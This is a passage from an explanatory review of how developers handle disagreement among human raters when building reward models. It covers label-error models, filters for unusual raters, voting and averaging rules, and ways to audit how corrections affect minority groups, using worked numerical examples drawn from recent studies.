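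If strict raters only look more consistent, removing the others would replace one standard of harm with another while appearing to remove noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters in this way improves reward models.

### Does a task have one truth or several?

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, use a statistical model to divide labelling errors into three parts:

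label = truth + item error + rater error + situational error

Item error comes from ambiguous or difficult items. Rater error comes from lasting traits, such as a lack of expertise, and situational error from passing conditions, such as fatigue. To allow for legitimate disagreement, a second version of the model lets the truth differ between raters:

truth for one rater = shared truth + that rater's own interpretation

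The researchers tested the model on the 500 items from *VariErr NLI*, which four people had labelled. Two months later, the same four people judged the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. The results depended heavily on what counted as an error. The table gives the standard deviation, in log-odds, of error rates across items and across raters.

| Definition of an error | Between items | Between raters |
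|---|---|---|
| The label differs from the one that got the most approval | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| The rater later rejected their own explanation | 0.05 | 1.19 |

The odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others under the first definition, but about a third lower under the second. People apparently stood by their readings of ambiguous items even when others disagreed. The first result partly follows from how ambiguity was defined, because an item counted as ambiguous if raters had approved more than one label for it.

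The model also estimated situational error at 0.22, but this figure is weak evidence about fatigue or distraction because nobody had labelled the items twice. Chew and colleagues instead scored each label in two ways and treated the scores as two trials.

To test whether the task has one truth or several, they examined which raters approved whose labels. If there is one truth, most of the variation in approval should come from the items, because all raters will struggle with the same ones. If there are several, some pairs of raters should regularly approve each other's labels while other pairs don't.

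| Source of variation in approval | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The rater judging the label | 1.16 | 49% |
| The item | 0.94 | 40% |
| The particular pair of raters | 0.23 | 10% |
| The rater who gave the label | 0.02 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits the idea of several truths better, but the table supports this only weakly. The largest source of variation is that some people approved fewer labels than others regardless of who gave them, which psychometricians would call severity. The effect of particular pairs of labeler and judge is better evidence of different interpretations, but it is only a quarter as large as the effect of items. Some of it may come from people approving their own labels, which they judged in 4 of the 16 pairs.

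Four people are also too few for a reliable estimate of how much raters vary. The standard deviation for the rater judging the label was 1.08, but even if the researchers knew each person's strictness exactly, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 4.

The researchers caution that a pattern of agreement doesn't prove that several answers are right. Two raters might agree because they both rely too much on how many words the statements share, or because they are experts and the others are not. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that the same four raters had different habits. One chose "neutral" most often, and another "contradiction". These habits could reflect different ideas of what follows from a statement, or just different ways of handling doubt.

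A developer can still use the test to decide where to spend money. If most disagreement comes from the items, clearer items and instructions should help. If most comes from the raters, Chew and colleagues recommend collecting more information about each person and keeping the individual labels.

### Keeping disagreement that follows raters' backgrounds

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) keeps disagreement between groups of raters and removes other disagreement as noise. It resembles the Dawid-Skene model but gives each item a separate correct label for each group, such as men and women. It assumes that each rater reports their group's label with some probability, called competence, and otherwise answers independently of the item. It estimates the labels and each rater's competence together.

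In a simulation of 150 raters, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority that sometimes disagreed with everyone else, NUTMEG recovered the minority's labels much better than methods that assume a single correct label. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the most similar of those methods. Assuming a single correct label can therefore make competent raters look careless.

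Smaller groups need more ratings per item. With five ratings per item, NUTMEG was 92% accurate for a group that made up 30% of raters. A group that made up 10% would have needed more than 15 ratings per item for the same accuracy, partly because five randomly assigned raters would include nobody from that group 59% of the time.

The researchers then trained language models on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's ratings better than models trained on raw ratings or a single label per item. For offensiveness, the differences were not significant, which Ivey and colleagues attribute to opinions that did not divide by group.

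NUTMEG can't remove a bias that a whole group shares, because it treats the group's usual answer as correct. Suppose five raters from one group check a confident but false medical answer, and four of them accept it. If each has a competence of 0.8 and otherwise guesses between "true" and "false", each reports the group's label 90% of the time. The model then favours "true" as the group's label by 729 to 1 (9³), and estimates a lower competence for the rater who noticed the error. If every group makes the same mistake, every group's label will be wrong. The politeness test couldn't have exposed this bias, because it measured how well the models matched the groups' own ratings.

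The method can also discard a legitimate opinion that doesn't correlate with group membership. In *PluriHarms*, raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, although differences between prompts limited how much these traits could explain. Xu and Jurgens warn against assuming that people's group identity predicts their individual judgments, and cite evidence that moral values affect judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does.

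Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could group people by how they rate instead of by demographics, though they haven't tested this. This might capture opinions that demographic groups miss. But people who are all swayed by a confident tone would form their own group, and NUTMEG would preserve their bias as if it were a point of view.

Anchor items could help when the disagreement is about a fact. If a group often accepts confident false answers on anchor items, the developer can estimate that bias and correct for it on similar questions, while leaving the group's ratings of politeness alone. Raters would have to score accuracy and tone separately, because a high overall score for a kind but false answer doesn't show whether they missed the error or valued the kindness.

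## What is lost when disagreement is removed along with bias?

Correcting for bias can also remove a minority's views, because an unusual rating may reflect either one. Those views may come from a value that other raters don't share, or from a problem that only a few raters noticed. But keeping every rating also keeps prejudice, carelessness and factual mistakes.

### How a correction can overrule a minority

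*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a study of polarised ratings, points out that most raters may miss coded language that the targeted group recognises. Suppose ten raters score two answers from 0 to 100, and answer A contains a coded insult. All ten give B 60. The eight who miss the insult give A 70, and the two who recognise it give A 10.

| Method | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58 | 60 | B |
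| Majority vote | 8 votes | 2 votes | A |
| Average without scores over 30 points from the median | 70 | 60 | A |
| Partial pooling of raters' preferences | 66 | 60 | A |
| Correction for severity | 64 | 60 | A |

Majority vote doesn't count how strongly raters prefer a response. Eight raters who prefer A by only 10 points outvote two who prefer B by 50. The outlier filter deletes the two low scores.

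Partial pooling does harm here if the developer has plenty of data on the eight raters but little on the other two. On average, the ten raters prefer B by 2 points. If the two raters' own data gets a weight of 0.2, their estimated preference for B is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 2 = 11.6 points instead of 50. The estimated average across all ten raters then favours A by 5.7 points. Something similar may have happened to some of the 28% of PRISM raters whose ratings PEBS predicted less accurately than a common line did.

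For the severity correction, suppose that half the answers the two raters see contain such insults. Their scores are then 30 points lower than the others' on average, so the developer adds 30 points to each of their scores, which raises their 10 for A to 40. If only the other eight raters scored B, A now wins. If all ten scored both answers, the correction would also raise B's average, to 66, and B would still win.

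The plain average doesn't always protect a minority either. If only one rater in ten had recognised the insult, A would have averaged 64 and won.

### Filters that remove unusual raters

Researchers often exclude people whose ratings look unusual. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) dropped one rater partly because that person marked far more errors than the others, 2.28 standard deviations above the mean. Such a rater may be careless, or may be catching errors that others miss.

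Other filters remove disputed items. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) deleted explanations whose quality scores had a standard deviation above 1.25, which left only those that people roughly agreed on.

Comparing raters with themselves is safer for dissenters than comparing them with other raters. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of image attractiveness ratings, flagged people whose repeated scores for the same image differed unusually much. But it also flagged those who gave almost everything the same score. *SessionIntentBench* (2025) excluded workers who nearly always chose one option, on the grounds that they were probably not engaged. That is usually a fair assumption, but a careful rater can have a reason for giving the same score repeatedly.

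### Psychiatrists with different standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then scored 360 answers that four language models had given to invented messages about mental health. They scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about answers concerning ADHD.

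Reliability was lowest for "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer stated the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist, whose scores averaged 2.1, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Another, whose scores averaged 3.8, thought it enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

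A filter for near-constant ratings could have removed the strict psychiatrist. A many-facet Rasch model with a severity term for each criterion would have treated most of the gap as severity. That adjustment might do little harm in training, because the 28 answers to which this psychiatrist gave a different score would still stand out. It would matter more when deciding whether to release the chatbot, because it would hide that one of the three experts found nearly every answer inadequate.

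Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. The evidence is good on boundaries, where the stated rule matches the scores, but weaker elsewhere, because no rater scored the same answer twice and the study therefore can't show how much of the disagreement was noise. The interviews also took place after the scoring, and people's explanations of their own judgments can be unreliable.

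A steady gap between raters is enough to make Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, negative. If one rater always gave a 4 and another always gave a 2, alpha would be about −1, although they never ranked two answers differently. The researchers take the alpha of −0.20 for boundaries to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, but a steady gap could also explain it.

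### The line between hateful and offensive

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed about 950 posts in the test set, and for 405 of these (42.6%) they were split only between "hateful" and "offensive". If the disagreements had been spread evenly over the three pairs of labels, each pair would have had at most a third, so disagreement was moderately concentrated on this pair.

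Raters had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. On posts split between "hateful" and "offensive", two raters' highlights overlapped about as much when they chose different labels (0.59) as when they chose the same one (0.57). This suggests they noticed the same words but disagreed about whether those words made the post hateful or offensive. However, a careless rater might also highlight an obvious slur, and a 2–1 split among three raters can result from one person's mistake.

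The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model, to label posts.

| Training method | Accuracy where raters agreed | Accuracy where they disagreed | Confidence when wrong about hateful/offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| Share of raters who chose each label | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| Separate predictions for each rater, then averaged | 83% | 55% | 50% |

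Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that none of these methods recovers what majority vote discards. Their accuracy measure is a poor test of this conclusion because it apparently treats the majority label as correct, so a model that learned the minority's view would score lower. When three raters split 2–1, one of them chosen at random would match the majority label only 67% of the time.

The third method was also a weak test of modelling individuals, because it covered only the 106 raters who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and averaging the predictions for them again favoured the majority view. The fall in confidence is more useful, because developers could send posts to a person for review when the model is unsure. The study used one dataset and didn't test a reward model.

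### Does keeping every rating train a better model?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared ways of handling disagreement in training. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany each rate five chatbot answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity and four other qualities. An average of 3.1 people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and their scores differed about 85% of the time.

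The researchers used the toxicity ratings to train seven language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the change in toxicity score from the untrained models. The label counts are estimates based on the size of the dataset.

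| Treatment of disagreement | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's score, chosen at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, and that majority vote and consensus filtering weaken training by suppressing minority views. But differences in the amount of data probably explain part of the result. Choosing one rater at random preserves the proportion of dissenting scores, on average, yet it reduced toxicity by 0.096 less than keeping all the scores did, with about a third as many labels. The unanimous set was far smaller still. The researchers report no comparison that gave every method the same number of labels.

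Averaging may have beaten majority vote because its labels were less noisy. The amount of data can't explain the difference, since both methods produced one label per answer. If three people give an answer 2, 3 and 4, there is no majority. The researchers broke such ties at random, so majority vote often amounted to picking one rater, and its results were similar to that method's. Averaging uses all three scores and gives the answer a 3.

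Averaging also erases disagreement, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using all the information in the ratings, but not that the disagreement itself helped. A lower toxicity score from GPT-4o-mini also doesn't show that the models served minority raters better.

Simplifying the rating scale can also lose information. Training on "agree" or "disagree" reduced toxicity by 0.198, compared with 0.242 for the five-point scale. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it also had less data.

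### Correcting the scale but keeping differences in content

A developer can estimate a rater's severity from anchor items that raise no question of values, then adjust all of the rater's scores to correct for it. Suppose a rater scores the anchor items 15 points too low and scores jokes about religion 40 points lower than other people do. Adding 15 points to all of this rater's scores leaves a difference of 25 points on the jokes, which may reflect a real objection. This method requires anchor items and assumes that the rater uses the scale the same way for both kinds of output.

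### Training on all the votes

Developers can also train on every vote instead of one verdict per pair. Suppose that, across many similar pairs, 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model trained on all their votes scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the developer instead collects three votes per pair and keeps only the majority verdict, A wins 65% of the pairs and the score gap grows to 0.61. With 25 votes per pair, A wins 85% and the gap is 1.7. Majority voting exaggerates the preference more as the number of votes per pair increases.

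Keeping the votes doesn't guarantee that the trained chatbot reflects them. With τ = 0.1, a reward lead of 0.41 multiplies A's odds by about 58 in the optimal solution, so a model that started out equally likely to give either answer would give A 98% of the time. It would keep the 60–40 split only with τ = 1, which also weakens the effect of every other difference in reward.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that choosing one best answer is often the wrong goal. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. The researchers had 20 Malaysians judge three answers to each of 107 prompts. Three people judged each prompt, and they could accept as many answers as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority.

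That figure shows that a rule with a single winner discards many answers that people would accept. It doesn't by itself show that the raters had different cultural perspectives. They accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two majority-approved answers. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the vote count doesn't distinguish a valid losing answer from an invalid one.

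### Separate models for groups or individuals

Training a separate model on each group's ratings keeps the majority from outvoting a minority. In another experiment by Ali and colleagues, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White people's ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black people's.

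The last two results don't show that liberal or White raters gave better feedback. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, so the groups seem to have had different standards. GPT-4o-mini's standard may have been closer to one group's than the other's.

Training separate models also requires enough data from each group and a way to decide which model each user gets. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how often they agree, which gives each model more data than a single rater could.

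### Choosing a voting rule openly

Any way of combining ratings is a voting rule, even if the developer thinks of it as statistics. In the coded-insult example, majority vote chooses A and the average chooses B. A rule that maximises the satisfaction of the worst-off group also chooses B, and would still do so if only one rater in a hundred recognised the insult. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) mentions MaxMin-RLHF as a training method based on this idea.

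Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, suggest giving demographic groups something close to a veto over what counts as safe. They used ratings of chatbot conversations to learn simple rules for what each group considers unsafe. For most groups, some rules identified conversations that the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. Millennials, for example, were more likely than older raters to object when a chatbot responded kindly to a claim that the Earth is flat and then changed the subject.

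The researchers propose adding such rules to the majority's, so that an objection from any group counts. If five groups each object to a different 4% of answers, the chatbot would have to avoid 20% of them. The added rules can also only make the standard stricter. They would not help people whose ordinary speech the majority wrongly considers toxic, which is a known problem with African American speech, according to *Are we chasing ghosts?*

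### The case against keeping every difference

A dissenting rating isn't necessarily legitimate, because the rater may not have been paying attention. Even researchers who favour keeping disagreement remove inattentive raters. Ali and colleagues excluded about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or showing other signs of carelessness, so "all ratings" in their experiment meant all ratings from the remaining participants.

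Prejudice is harder to filter out than carelessness, because a prejudiced rater can be attentive and consistent. Training on all the ratings gives a prejudice weight in proportion to how many raters share it. Training a separate model for a prejudiced group would optimize that model for the group's prejudice. A rule that protects the worst-off group could worsen the answers everyone else gets if that group is satisfied only by demeaning ones. Deciding which ratings to exclude as prejudiced requires a moral judgment that can't be derived from statistics.

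Votes are also a poor guide to facts. If most raters believe a confident false answer, a reward model trained on every rater's votes will still score that answer above the correct one. The developer should correct the majority's judgment in such cases.

Xu and colleagues reply that most disagreement isn't error. They cite research that found disagreement in over 30% of examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. This is a good reason not to discard disputed items automatically. But the figure provides little information about directional bias, because being misled by a confident tone isn't usually counted as annotation error.

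The objection to keeping every difference is strongest for facts and weakest for values. But some disputes about values can be turned into questions that raters can answer reliably. A developer could decide that a mental-health chatbot must always say it is an AI, then ask raters only whether it did. Oesterling and colleagues recommend clarifying ambiguous rules in this way, but note that the new wording often favours one side's values. Xu and colleagues suggest recording dissenting opinions, as courts do when they must issue a single ruling.

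### Checking what a correction has done

A developer can compare results for each group before and after a correction. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of raters, and the table shows how often the reward model predicts people's choices.

| Raters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | 74% |
| Minority | 66% | 58% |
| Everyone | 69.6% | 72.4% |

The overall figure improves even though the model has become much worse at predicting the minority's choices. Predicting those choices less well may be an improvement if anchor items show that the minority often accepted false answers. Developers should therefore report results for factual questions and questions of value separately.

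Xu and colleagues suggest measuring "minority regret", which is how much worse off a group is with the shared model than with one trained for that group. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes another option, which is to compare the whole distribution of labels with the model's predictions. If raters split 60–40 and the model predicts 90–10, the model favors the same answer as most raters, but its prediction is off by 0.3 for each answer, a total difference of 0.6.

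Developers can also change the combined labels to meet a fairness target. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) tests a method that works on the output of either majority vote or the Dawid-Skene model. Its target, demographic parity, requires a label to be equally common across groups. If comments from one group really are toxic more often than comments from another, meeting that target exactly would make some labels wrong.

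Decisions about excluding raters need checks too. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a separate quality-control team could exclude raters only for reasons unrelated to the measures under test. The team excluded one, and the researchers reported that restoring that person's 14 reviews would change the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. This was a good safeguard against choosing exclusions to suit the result, although the team could still exclude raters for low agreement with others.

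These comparisons require the original ratings. HelpSteer2 at first included only average scores, but its developers later added the individual ones. Xu and colleagues want other datasets to include individual scores too, though they acknowledge that preserving disagreement requires more money and computation. Jafari and colleagues recommend reporting agreement for each criterion and sending the most disputed cases to a person.

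Small groups are hard to audit even with complete records. With 50 comparisons from a minority, a measured accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a developer could easily miss a substantial loss of accuracy.
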